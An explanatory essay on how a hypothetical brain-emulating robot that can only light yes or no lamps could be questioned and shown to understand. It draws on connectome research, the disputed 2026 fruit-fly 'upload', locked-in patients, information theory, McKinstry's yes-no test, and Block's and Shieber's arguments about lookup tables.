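# Questioning and advising a brain-emulating robot that can only signal yes or no

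## The robot, its copied brain and its two signals

A brain-emulating robot is a hypothetical machine whose behaviour comes from a computer copy of a human brain. The one considered here has microphones and cameras that work as well as ordinary ears and eyes, so it can follow a conversation, read a page held up to it and see who has come into the room. It has no voice, hands or face. It has two lamps on its front, one for yes and one for no, and only one can light at a time. Whether a visitor greets it, explains a contract to it or warns it about tomorrow's repairs, it can respond only by lighting one of the lamps or leaving both dark.

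Nobody can build such a robot yet, but parts of the problem already exist separately. Neuroscientists run computer models of insect brains inside simulated bodies, and doctors care for people who hear every word but can answer only with their eyes or not at all.

An engineer could easily end up with a robot that has rich senses but can answer only with two lamps, because connecting a copied brain to the world is a separate job from copying it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the whole field, point out that a brain model with a body needs light and sound encoded as neural activity, and neural activity decoded into language or movement. The output can fail while the input works. To speak, a brain has to drive the muscles of breathing, the larynx, the tongue and the lips through nerves that leave the brainstem and the spinal cord.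 A scan of the brain alone does not include those muscles, so the builder has to invent the rest of the path. A builder who cannot do that well enough for speech might settle for choosing a group of neurons and letting one pattern of their activity light the yes lamp and another the no lamp. The person or program that does this conversion is the decoder.

The robot may also be limited to two lamps because its copy of the brain's speech and movement areas is faulty, even if the connections to the lamps are fine. In that case, an observer has less reason to trust the parts of the copy that seem to work.

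When a lamp lights, an observer can doubt whether the machine has a mind, whether that mind produced the signal rather than the decoder, the questioner or chance, whether it understands what people ask it, and whether it can take advice and make decisions. Taking advice and making decisions requires what doctors and lawyers call decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, appreciate and reason about a choice and to express it.

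Any one of these doubts can be justified when the others are not. A mind could be clear while its decoder lights the lamps at random. It could control the lamps well but have lost its understanding of English in the copying. It could understand the sentence "We want to switch you off tonight" and still be unable to weigh what that would mean for it. And a pocket calculator with two lamps would answer any number of questions about sums correctly without having a mind.

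### Emulation and simulation

Whether the robot runs on a copied brain depends on whether it emulates the original brain or only simulates it, a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008 and that Zanichelli and colleagues adopt. Given the same inputs and starting conditions as the original, a simulation produces the same outputs but may not reproduce the internal processes behind them. An emulation produces the same outputs by carrying out the same internal causal processes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail, so it behaves as the original does for the same reasons.

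Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It picks up the writer's style and opinions and can produce convincing new entries. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory, or report that there was none. They differ because a diary holds far too little information to work out the state of the writer's brain.

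Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the survey, give the minimum that a model must meet before it counts as an emulation. It must

- cover approximately all the neurons;
- follow an accurate map of the connections, down to the individual synapse (the contact point between two neurons);
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least "point neurons", which treat each cell as a single unit without a shape;
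- run at the timescale on which neurons fire.

A model that meets all five may still be a poor likeness of the biological brain. The survey treats faithfulness as a separate quantity, to be measured against that brain, and does not cover consciousness or the survival of a personality.

A model can meet the first requirement without including every neuron. The full text sets the threshold for "whole brain" at 90 percent of the neurons, while the web edition requires 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. In a human brain of about 86 billion neurons, even the stricter figure allows more than four billion to be missing. That is probably enough to include the areas that drive speech, so a copy such as the robot's could qualify as a whole-brain emulation and still be unable to speak.

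An observer could not tell an emulation from a simulation by watching the lamps alone, because the two differ by definition in what causes their behaviour, and the lamps show only the effects. For any finite list of questions that the robot has answered, a programmer could store the questions and answers in a table, wire it to a second pair of lamps, and match the robot's performance on that list. Lifelike behaviour does not require a copied brain either. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fruit fly that walks and flies realistically. It is controlled by an artificial neural network that researchers trained to mimic recordings of real flies, without copying a fly's wiring.

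New questions help somewhat, since a simulation tends to fail on matters its makers did not prepare it for. But this test is weaker when the robot can answer only with two lamps. Suppose someone asks whether the front door of the robot's childhood home was green. If the diary model had to answer in a paragraph of prose, its inventions might expose it, but with two lamps it only has to guess, and the guess may well be right. A true emulation that has forgotten the door cannot signal "I don't remember". The questioner can first ask whether it remembers the door, but a diary model can guess at that answer too. To find out which kind of machine the robot is, somebody has to examine how its makers built it and what goes on inside it.

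### How far the copying has come

An emulation starts from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. To make one, researchers fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices under an electron microscope and use software to trace each nerve fibre from slice to slice. They then correct the software's mistakes by hand. The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with some from the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle where one of the survey's authors works.

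| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map at the level of synapses | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole nervous system, from several individuals | crawling and other basic behaviour in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain of a female; brain and nerve cord of a male | whole-brain models that predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons | single regions, such as a 230,000-neuron column of visual cortex |
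| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007 percent of the brain | simplified runs near human scale, as feasibility tests |

The gap between the last two rows and the first two comes more from missing data than from limited computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model would need about ten billion billion operations a second and one to three million gigabytes of memory, and they consider memory and the links between processors tighter limits than processing speed. A connectome shows how many contacts there are between two cells, but not how strong each contact is, how it changes with learning, or how chemicals such as dopamine alter the whole circuit. Recordings of living brains could supply some of this information, but no one has yet recorded nearly all of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half of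 the worm's nervous system and about 80 percent of a young zebrafish's brain. In humans, researchers can record single cells only in clinical settings and in tiny volumes of the brain.

The scan destroys the brain, and modellers use the same recordings both to tune a model and to check it. Anyone who copied a human brain for the robot with today's methods would have almost no cell-by-cell record of how the original behaved, and could not go back to record more.

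In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported estimates that a full emulation of a zebrafish larva or a fruit fly is three to eight years away, and one of a human brain a few decades away. These estimates come from people who work on the problem and hope it will be funded, so they may be optimistic.

### The fruit fly of March 2026

On 7 March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup that eventually wants to emulate human brains, presented a video of what it called the first multi-behaviour brain upload. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, then announced in a post that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In the video, a virtual fly walks through a sandy arena, stops to clean its antennae, turns towards food and eats. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain, which has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, within two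 years.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which followed on 10 March, is much more modest. The team combined parts that other researchers had already published. The brain is a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs while slowly leaking charge, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and resets. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) explains that all the neurons share the same settings. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is c × A, where A is the number of synapses from the first to the second, with a minus sign if the first inhibits the second, and c is a single number for the entire brain that the modellers found by trial and error.

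The virtual fly then runs in a loop. Touching virtual sugar or collecting virtual dust activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model computes its response, the software converts the activity of a few output neurons into simple commands, and the body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next. Two kinds of output neuron control steering, another sets forward speed, one extends the mouthparts and a few more start grooming. A real fly, by comparison, has over a thousand neurons carrying commands down from the brain. For walking, the copied wiring supplies only commands such as "forward" or "left", and separate controllers that learned to walk by imitating real flies move the legs. Eon's team says it chose the links between brain and body by hand, "somewhat arbitrarily". The team adds that the activity in the visual system is largely decorative, and that learning,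 hunger, hormones and other internal states are mostly missing.

The sharpest criticism came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which wants brain emulation to succeed. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the foundation argues that a body that can already walk and groom hides the failures of whatever brain is attached to it. Random noise could drive the same body and make it look like a fly. The arena may also offer only one sensible action at each moment, in which case a viewer cannot tell a decision from a reflex the designers built in. The foundation instead wants evidence from inside the model that its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, that it has the fly's internal compass, and that it carries the memories of one particular fly.

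Two percentages that circulated with the news, 91 and 95, were wrongly treated as measures of how good the copy was, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a Russian science newspaper's review of the affair. The 91 percent is the share of the Shiu paper's 164 testable predictions, all about feeding and antennal grooming, that agreed with experiments. The 95 percent is not in that paper and first appeared in Eon's announcements. By mid-October 2026, Eon had not published a peer-reviewed account of how it joined the brain to the body.

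The critics are right about the word "upload", and Eon concedes most of the facts they rely on in its own technical post. Still, a model built from little more than wiring predicted which neurons matter for two behaviours in living flies, and most of those predictions held up. That evidence supports the brain model, but it existed before anyone attached a body to the model. Shiu is now an engineer at Eon with a stake in the company, and he also co-wrote the 2025 survey.

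Like the robot, the fly has a large brain model, a small set of hand-made connections and an observer who sees only the final output. The brain model has to do even less to operate two lamps than to make a body walk, and a group at the University of Washington has since made a fly's body walk using a worm's neural wiring.

### Newer work

The most important result since March is a more complete map of the fruit fly's nervous system, the full connectome of a male, published in *Cell* in September 2026. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) puts it at over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections. It includes the nerve cord, which Eon's model lacked. The nerve cord is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord and carries commands from the brain towards the muscles. Within days, programmers had built demonstrations in which the mapped fly played Doom, Super Mario 64 and the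 rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault examined the demonstrations and found most of them unimpressive as science. The Beat Saber player had learned a single track and made little use of its visual input, and others had trained so much extra software around the connectome that the connectome hardly mattered. He concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly and that a full loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome was still a research problem.

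Researchers are working on that loop. Two preprints from the autumn, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) and *The cyborg fly* (2026), study the path from brain to body. The subtitle of the second summarizes its result as "reflexes survive engineered actuators, coordination needs stand-ins". If that holds for larger animals, it fits the robot rather well, because a simple signal gets through makeshift connections more easily than speech, which requires very demanding coordination.

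Work on humans uses the term "digital twins", which emulation researchers would consider too strong. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a project, announced on 2 November, to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* covers a study with models of 6,986 people, each made of 90 brain regions and adjusted until its simulated scan resembled the person's own. Such models may prove useful in medicine, but these scans cannot resolve single neurons, and a model that fits the scan without including the underlying cells and synapses is a simulation in the sense defined above.

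### Patients who can barely answer

There is no robot to test, so the nearest evidence comes from three medical conditions. In all three, the patient has a living human brain and was a known person before the illness or injury. Doctors can therefore take for granted that the patient is the kind of being that can have a mind, and ask whether the patient is conscious now and what the patient wants to tell them.

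Locked-in syndrome leaves a conscious person almost completely paralysed, most often after a brainstem stroke. Patients can usually still hear, think, blink and move their eyes up and down. Most communicate through blinks and eye movements, for example by looking up for yes and down for no. They are the closest match to the robot in how little they can signal, but their signals travel through their own nerves and muscles and a helper only has to watch their eyes, while the robot's signal passes through a decoder that somebody designed.

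Patients in the completely locked-in state can no longer communicate even with their eyes. The condition occurs mainly late in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. These patients can answer only through equipment that measures activity in the brain or body and converts it into a yes or a no, so they depend on a decoder, as the robot does. But they may have no working way to communicate at all, and their sight may have deteriorated, whereas the robot has its lamps from the start and sees normally.

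In cognitive motor dissociation, by contrast, a patient with a severe brain injury appears not to respond to instructions at the bedside. If a doctor asks the patient to move a hand, nothing happens. But when the doctor repeats the request during a brain scan or scalp recording, the patient's brain activity changes in step with the instructions. This shows that the patient can follow a command, but answering a question requires more, and many of these patients never achieve a reliable yes or no. The injury may also have damaged memory, attention or language. The robot's copied brain never had such an injury, but the copying may have introduced faults that no neurologist has seen in a patient.

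## The view that yes and no are enough

The most optimistic view is that the only drawback of the robot's two lamps is that they make it slow. It can spell out any message if someone is patient enough to ask it about letters. People can also ask it questions as long and difficult as they like, because the limit of two signals applies only to its answers.

### Spelling with two lamps

Suppose the robot has the letter M in mind. A questioner asks whether the letter is between A and M, and the yes lamp lights. The robot then signals no when asked whether the letter is between A and G, whether it is between H and J, whether it is K, and whether it is L, so it must be M. Each question roughly halves the number of letters that remain. Four yes-no answers can distinguish only 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possibilities, but five can distinguish 32, so five questions are always enough for an alphabet of 26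 letters.

Choosing a letter conveys log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits of information if all 26 letters are equally likely. A bit is the information in one answer when yes and no are equally likely beforehand and the observer always reads the answer correctly. Each letter takes a whole number of questions, but a questioner who groups the letters well can identify six of them in four questions and the other 20 in five, for an average of 4.77. If every letter takes five questions, six of the 32 possible combinations of answers are left over, and these could stand for a space, a question mark or "I made a mistake".

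Spelling also lets a robot say that it has forgotten the colour of its childhood front door. "I don't remember" takes 13 letters and 65 answers, or about eleven minutes at ten seconds per answer. The diary model could spell too, but it could no longer rely on lucky guesses.

Real messages need fewer answers than this, because some letters are more likely than others. After a Q, the next letter is almost certainly U. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that a letter of English carries only about one bit for a reader who knows the text before it. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) uses this figure in an argument about stored answers. If an ideal guesser proposed the letters, the robot would need about one answer per letter. Human helpers and predictive software guess less well, and their guesses can influence what the robot ends up saying.

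### When the lamps are sometimes wrong

So far the lamps have always shown what the mind meant. If the decoder sometimes lights the wrong one, each answer carries less. Let p be the proportion of wrong answers. The capacity of the yes-no channel, the most information that an answer can carry on average, is then

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p), the entropy of the error rate, measures in bits how uncertain the questioner still is about the intended answer after seeing the lamp. Dividing 4.7 by the capacity gives the smallest average number of answers needed for each letter.

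| Answers the observer reads correctly | Bits in each answer | Answers for each letter, at least | Answers for "I don't remember", at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 | 4.7 | 61 |
| 90 percent | 0.53 | 8.9 | 115 |
| 70 percent | 0.12 | 40 | 515 |
| 60 percent | 0.03 | 162 | 2,100 |
| 50 percent | 0 | impossible | impossible |

When the lamps are right 70 percent of the time, spelling takes more than eight times as long as it does with perfect lamps. At 50 percent, the signals are unrelated to what the mind intends, so repeating a question does not help. Lamps that are always wrong are as good as perfect ones if the questioner knows to read each signal as its opposite.

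These figures are minimums. Shannon proved that codes can come as close to them as one likes, with as few errors as one likes, but such codes are elaborate and treat a long message as a single block. A person asking plain questions needs more answers. At 90 percent reliability, five questions asked once each give the right letter only 59 percent of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises this to 87 percent but takes 15 answers, and asking five times raises it to 96 percent but takes 25. At 70 percent reliability, asking each question 15 times takes 75 answers per letter and still gives the wrong letter almost a quarter of the time.

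Because the robot hears normally, the questioner can read back what she has so far and let it object. This makes efficient methods much simpler to use, though it does not raise the capacity of the yes-or-no signal.

The formula also assumes that every answer has the same chance of being wrong, whether the intended answer was yes or no, and whatever happened on the previous question. A real decoder might drift over the afternoon or stick on yes. A questioner who repeats a question ten times while the decoder is stuck will get the same wrong answer ten times and may become certain of it.

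### A book dictated by blinking

Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor of the French magazine *Elle*, had a stroke in December 1995 that left him with locked-in syndrome. He dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997), by blinking his left eyelid. An assistant recited the alphabet from the most to the least common letter in French, starting E, S, A, R, I, N, and he blinked when she reached the one he wanted.

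By the usual figures, Bauby's book took about 200,000 blinks, at about two minutes a word. People ordinarily speak at around 200 words a minute, which is some 400 times faster. At Bauby's speed, a fifty-word objection to a medical treatment would take an hour and forty minutes.

Bauby's method used more questions than halving does. Each letter the assistant read out was in effect a question, and an open eye meant no. If all letters were equally common and she read them in alphabetical order, she would have read out 13.5 on average. The French frequency order cuts that to roughly seven, while halving takes fewer than five questions. But Bauby had to act only once for each letter he chose, and he did not have to work out which part of the alphabet it was in. A robot that can light a lamp without effort might prefer halving.

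Bauby's book is good evidence that a mind able to compose a long, original text can communicate it through a single signal. However, the people around him already knew he could write, and he needed no decoder. To spell out a message, the robot must also know how words are spelt, keep its place in a sentence for many minutes and be willing to cooperate. A copy with faulty language areas might understand speech well and still fail at this, so an observer would also want to ask it direct questions.

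### Long questions with short answers

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by conversation. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Chris McKinstry, a Canadian computer consultant, thought the test too dependent on the judge and too all-or-nothing to help anyone building a machine. He proposed limiting the machine's replies to yes and no. *Minimum Intelligent Signal Test* (McKinstry, 1997) describes the procedure, which does not require the machine to write sentences.

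The testers first collect a number of questions, N. A question qualifies only if people answer it consistently, both when they try to answer sensibly and when they deliberately try not to. The testers put the questions to the machine in random order, and reshuffle them before any retest, so each must make sense by itself. A grader who does not know whose answers these are then marks each one as consistent or inconsistent with human intelligence. If I answers are consistent and E are inconsistent, the machine gets two scores,

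p(I) = I/N and p(E) = E/N,

which add up to 1. A machine that answers by tossing a coin will score about 0.5 on both. McKinstry calls a machine intelligent if its scores differ from a coin's by more than chance would explain. If they are statistically indistinguishable from an average person's, it has average human intelligence.

E stands for "evasive", and a high E also counts as a sign of intelligence. A machine is very unlikely to get every question wrong unless it knows the right answers. A robot that lit the wrong lamp every time because it wanted people to leave it alone would therefore reveal its intelligence.

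Someone answering 20 yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin has a 1 in 2²⁰ (1 in 1,048,576) chance of getting them all right, and the same chance of getting them all wrong. This figure applies to the robot only if it has never seen the questions and the right answers are evenly split between yes and no. If 15 of the 20 right answers were yes, a robot whose yes lamp was stuck on would score 75 percent. Researchers apply related but more careful statistics to patients' answers.

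Between 2000 and 2005 McKinstry collected questions from the public over the internet. Łupkowski and Jurowska (2019), in *The Minimum Intelligent Signal Test (MIST)*, reprint fifty of them, 25 of which have the answer yes. Some are simple, such as whether Greece is a country. Others are short but require more understanding. Answering "Is a cell something that can contain either a nucleus or a prisoner?" requires knowing two meanings of "cell", and answering "Are locks more useful when you have the key?" requires some idea of what people do with locks.

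Łupkowski and Jurowska also tried the questions on people. The 137 volunteers who answered them agreed closely with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Another 126 volunteers saw the same questions with answers, supposedly from a computer program, and rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with each answer. One volunteer, told that Napoleon was dead, objected that a roommate's cat called Napoleon was in good health. The kappa for this second group was only 0.05.

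This is weaker evidence against the test than it looks. People use a five-point scale in different ways, and Fleiss' kappa counts a split between "strongly agree" and "agree" as heavily as one between the two ends of the scale. McKinstry's grading can also work without human judges once people have settled the right answers. The result still suggests that an observer who sits in front of the robot and judges each answer as it comes will start finding excuses for it or faults in it.

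The robot could take a harder test than McKinstry's, which he limited to text because the machines of his day could handle little else. Each answer would still be a single bit, but the robot might have to understand a lot to reach it. For example, a questioner could ask, "Is the woman who came in after the doctor holding the cup that was on the table this morning?" To answer reliably, the robot has to parse the sentence, recognise two people and remember the cup. The questioner could also read it a ten-page lease and ask whether the tenant may keep a dog.

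Still, McKinstry's bar for intelligence is very low. Programs have beaten chance on two-choice tests by picking up shallow cues in the wording. McKinstry also planned a public store of a million validated items by 1 January 2000, for educational use, and suggested that machines might learn from such a collection. A machine with a copy could answer every question on the list perfectly by looking it up, and a million yes-no answers fit into 125 kilobytes.

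### A table with every answer in it

Ned Block's philosophy paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) had already taken this thought to its limit. Block imagines every conversation that two people could type in an hour. A huge team of programmers stores those in which all the second speaker's replies are sensible, perhaps modelling the replies on Block's Aunt Bertha. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block's smaller version is a branching tree, with one stored reply to each thing the judge might say at each point.

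Such a machine would respond sensibly for an hour to whatever anyone typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The cleverness in the replies belongs to the programmers. He concludes that behaviour alone, even the capacity to respond well to every possible question, is not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how the machine arrives at its responses.

Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that a lookup table only has to list the judge's side of the conversation, since that determines the machine's replies. The robot's two lamps would make the table simpler, because each entry would hold a single bit. McDermott also notes that a person takes longer over some sums than others, so lamps that responded as fast to "Is 40,803 divisible by 203?" as to "Is 4 an even number?" would arouse suspicion unless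 the forger added a delay.

The difficulty for the forger is the number of entries. If each letter carries one bit and each word has five letters, there are about 2⁵ʷ different questions of w words. Every extra word multiplies the number of entries by 32, and doubling the maximum question length squares it. The last column below assumes a storage density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre.

| Longest question | Entries in the table | Space for the table |
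|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 34 million | a grain of sand |
| 10 words | about 10¹⁵ | about a litre |
| 20 words | about 10³⁰ | about 1,300 cubic kilometres |
| 40 words | about 10⁶⁰ | a ball about 16 times as wide as Neptune's orbit |

Block cites a similar figure, the psychologist George Miller's estimate that about 10³⁰ twenty-word sentences are grammatical. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of these make sense and that an hour's test contains a hundred sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

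If a question can refer back to earlier ones, the forger has to count all the words since the conversation began. McKinstry's rule that each question must stand alone therefore helps the forger, because it limits the relevant length to a single question. The robot's eyes make a table much harder to build. Block argues that someone could tabulate sights as well as sentences, since eyes that deliver pictures made of dots can deliver only finitely many. But a picture of just 20 by 20 dots, each black or white, has about 10¹²⁰ versions. Most would look like noise, and a forger could treat many of the rest alike, but a great many would remain.

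None of this troubles Block much, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is and needs only a logically possible machine, whether or not anyone could build it. He also suggests that the machine might be more feasible than it sounds. Matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, so that a tape the size of a head could hold the whole table. The testers might agree to use Basic English, a simplified English with 850 words. A smaller table combined with some conversational tricks might do as well as an ordinary, easily bored person.

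McDermott disputes the verdict on the toaster. He points out that someone could make the table by automatically converting a working computer model of a mind, rather than having a team of programmers imagine replies. Software engineers do much the same when they speed up a program by working out results in advance. For the robot, this would mean running the copied brain on every possible question and storing which lamp lit. He argues that anyone who credits the original model with mental states should credit the converted version with them too. That is hard to accept for a table that only fetches a bit when asked a question, since any thinking took place while the table was being made. But his example does show that knowing the answers come from a table doesn't tell us how much work went into making it.

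### Proof by questioning

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible and asks what it would take for a real one to survive questioning. He borrows the interactive proof, which computer scientists introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, the checker asks randomly chosen questions instead of checking a written argument, as she would in an ordinary proof. She accepts a small, known risk of error, which she can reduce by asking more questions.

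One of his examples needs only one-bit answers, so the robot could take part in it. A questioner shows the robot two diagrams, each with thousands of points joined by lines. The robot claims that no renaming of the points would turn one diagram into the other. The questioner cannot check this herself in any reasonable time, so she secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the diagrams, shuffles the names of its points and redraws it. She then shows the robot the result and asks whether it came from the first diagram.

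If the diagrams are different and the robot can compare them, it will always be right. If they are the same, the redrawn copy contains no clue to which one she chose, so the robot can only guess. A false claim has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of surviving k rounds, which is 1 in 1,048,576 after 20 rounds, the same as with 20 of McKinstry's questions. Each answer only repeats what she already knows from the coin, but together the answers convince her of something she could not work out herself.

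Shieber treats the Turing test as an analogy to this, not as an interactive proof in the strict mathematical sense. What he wants to establish is a general capacity, the ability to respond sensibly to most of the questions that someone might ask, including those that nobody does ask. He compares it to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, the patch probably covers far more than half the board. Suppose that a machine counts as having the capacity if it would handle at least half of all possible questions properly, and that the tester passes it if it handles three quarters of a random sample of k. The chance of passing a machine that lacks the capacity is then below e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 140 million for 300. (Shieber prints 1 in 10¹⁰ for the second case, but his formula does not give that.)

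Those thresholds have to change for the robot, because lamps that light at random are right half the time. A machine that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will get 75 percent right. To establish that the robot knows more than half, the questioner has to show that it would get more than 75 percent of all questions right, so she might demand 90 percent on her sample. Shieber's general formula then puts the risk of wrongly passing the robot below e^(−0.045k) for k questions, or 1 in 90 after 100 questions and about 1 in 730,000 after 300. The test takes longer with two-lamp answers but still works if the decoder is good. If the lamps show the intended answer only 70 percent of the time, even a robot that knows every answer will fail unless the questioner repeats each question and takes the majority answer.

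The table fails because the questions are chosen at random. If the 300 questions were known in advance, a machine would need only 300 stored answers. Since they aren't, it has to store answers to a large share of all possible questions, and the number of those grows exponentially with question length. Leaving out half of them shrinks the table only as much as shortening every question by one bit, which is less than a quarter of a word.

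Shieber works out how long a test has to be by estimating how much information the universe could hold. He allows one bit in every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, the smallest scale at which storage makes physical sense, and multiplies by the largest volume that could have affected us since the Big Bang. This gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he raises to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. A table of that size could cover conversations of about 670 bits, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of talk. Later results in physics put the limit nearer 10¹²⁰ bits, however finely matter divides, which rules out Block's infinitely detailed tape. Even if the estimate of 10²⁰⁰ were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the test would need only about 800 words.

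In a sequel, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) adds that the machine has to fetch its answer in time. Nothing travels faster than light, so entries stored in distant galaxies are useless in a conversation. At the limits of physics, a memorising machine could pass a test of at most about 27 seconds, or 90 words of speech. With a realistic storage density and a radius of one mile, the limit falls to 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words. A questioner can therefore rule out a table of answers inside the robot just by asking unpredictable questions of more than a sentence or two.

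That conclusion depends on the questions being unpredictable. People who meet a talking machine tend to ask it the same things, and a table that covered only those could be quite small. Shieber warns about the "cooked demo", in which a presenter keeps to subjects that the machine can handle. Only the person who chose the questions knows that she chose them freely, so a film of somebody else's session with the robot proves very little, and the same goes for Eon's film of its virtual fly. The machine must also have no outside help. Shieber gives a six-line program that could pass two Turing tests at once by relaying each judge's messages to the other. The robot could get similar help from a person in the next room who controlled its lamps by radio.

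The argument also works only if the questioner can recognise a right answer, which is harder with lamps than in a conversation. A judge can see at once that a paragraph is nonsense, but she can tell whether a lit lamp is right only if the question has a definite answer that she knows. Nobody has a stock of long, random questions on every subject with agreed answers. She could use rules to generate questions, for example from stories about who put which cup in which cupboard, but then a short program that followed the same rules could answer them all without a table.

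That program illustrates a gap in Shieber's argument, which rules out memorising but does not establish that every machine that manages without it is intelligent. He has to assume that they all are as a separate premise, and he acknowledges that some other argument might defeat it. A language model trained on a diary can respond to far more questions than it could store answers to, so it is not a table either, and it satisfies the ban on memorising as easily as a copied brain does. Shieber regards this ban as a natural part of what people mean by intelligence. Block calls it ad hoc, and observes that by limiting how much a machine may store, his opponents accept his point that inner workings matter.

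Block also has examples that the ban does not cover. One is a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and could use the results to make a robot behave just as the person would. It needs no exponentially growing table. He thinks it is arguably unintelligent, because it computes trajectories and does not think about whatever the person is thinking about. He suggests the same of a computer that simulates a person's neurons, which is very similar to the robot with two lamps. In a footnote, however, he allows that some machines that work by manipulating symbols are intelligent. He says his examples are unintelligent because the causes and effects among their inner states do not mirror those among ours. An emulation's should mirror ours. Another example in the same paper is a robot run by a computer that works from a description of somebody's psychology. Block told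 Shieber in 2002 that his own original claim about this example went too far.

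## The view that yes and no cannot show understanding

Someone can accept that the robot could spell out a whole book and still deny that lighting the right lamp shows any understanding. Anyone who asks the robot a direct question does nearly all of a speaker's usual work by choosing the subject, phrasing the thought and limiting the possible replies to two. On this view, the robot contributes too little to the conversation to show that it has a mind.

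### Descartes' test

The French philosopher René Descartes gave an early version of the argument in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He proposed two tests to distinguish machines with human bodies from people. The first test is speech. Descartes allowed that a machine might utter words when touched. In the translation reproduced in *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge*, it "may demand what we wish to say to it" if touched in one place, and cry out that it is hurt if touched in another. But he thought no machine could arrange words in new ways to suit whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest person can. The second test is action. Descartes thought a machine might do many things better than a person but would fail at others, and that these failures would show it worked by the arrangement of its parts and not by knowledge.

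With only its yes and no lamps, the robot looks a lot like the kind of machine Descartes accepted was possible. An engineer could wire the yes lamp to light whenever someone says "Are you hurt?" When a visitor asks a person how the night was, the person chooses from an enormous number of suitable sentences, and the choice is evidence of what is going on in that person's head. When she asks the robot whether the night was bad, she supplies the sentence and the robot only accepts or rejects it.

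Descartes accepted signs in place of speech, though. He wrote of "words or other signs" and added that people born deaf and mute invent signs of their own to make themselves understood. The robot arranges signs when it spells out a message, so it can take his test whenever someone is willing to go through the alphabet with it.

Failing the test of speech also proves less than passing it. In the *Discourse*, Descartes concluded that animals have no reason because they have no language. But in 1649 he wrote to the English philosopher Henry More that nobody could prove that animals do not think, since the human mind cannot reach into their hearts. A woman who can no longer speak after a brainstem stroke fails the test because of damage that her doctors can see on a scan and that is unrelated to her understanding.

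### Davidson's interpreter

The American philosopher Donald Davidson made a stronger claim, about having thoughts as well as detecting them. In 1975 he argued that a creature cannot think unless it interprets the speech of another. *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson, 2001) collects the essays in which he developed the argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. To believe that a cup is on the table, a creature must grasp that the belief could be false.
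2. To grasp that, it needs the idea of objective truth, of how things are whatever anyone believes.
3. It can get this idea only by communicating with others.

In the basic situation, which Davidson calls triangulation, two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses. For example, a child says "cup", and an adult who also sees the cup responds to the word. Without the adult, Davidson thinks, nothing would determine whether the word was about the cup or about the pattern of light in the child's eye. He concludes that having thoughts requires understanding another person and being understood by one.

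He does not call this a proof and admits that an earlier version left many readers unpersuaded. One obvious objection is that babies and dogs seem to believe things. Some of his interpreters take him to mean only that nobody could ever confirm that a creature without language thinks, a much easier claim to accept.

Even in its strong form, the argument does not show that a locked-in patient lacks understanding, because she still interprets what people say to her, and people understood her for years. It would apply to a mind that had never shared a language with anyone. Whether it applies to the robot depends on whether the copy can treat the original's conversations as its own history.

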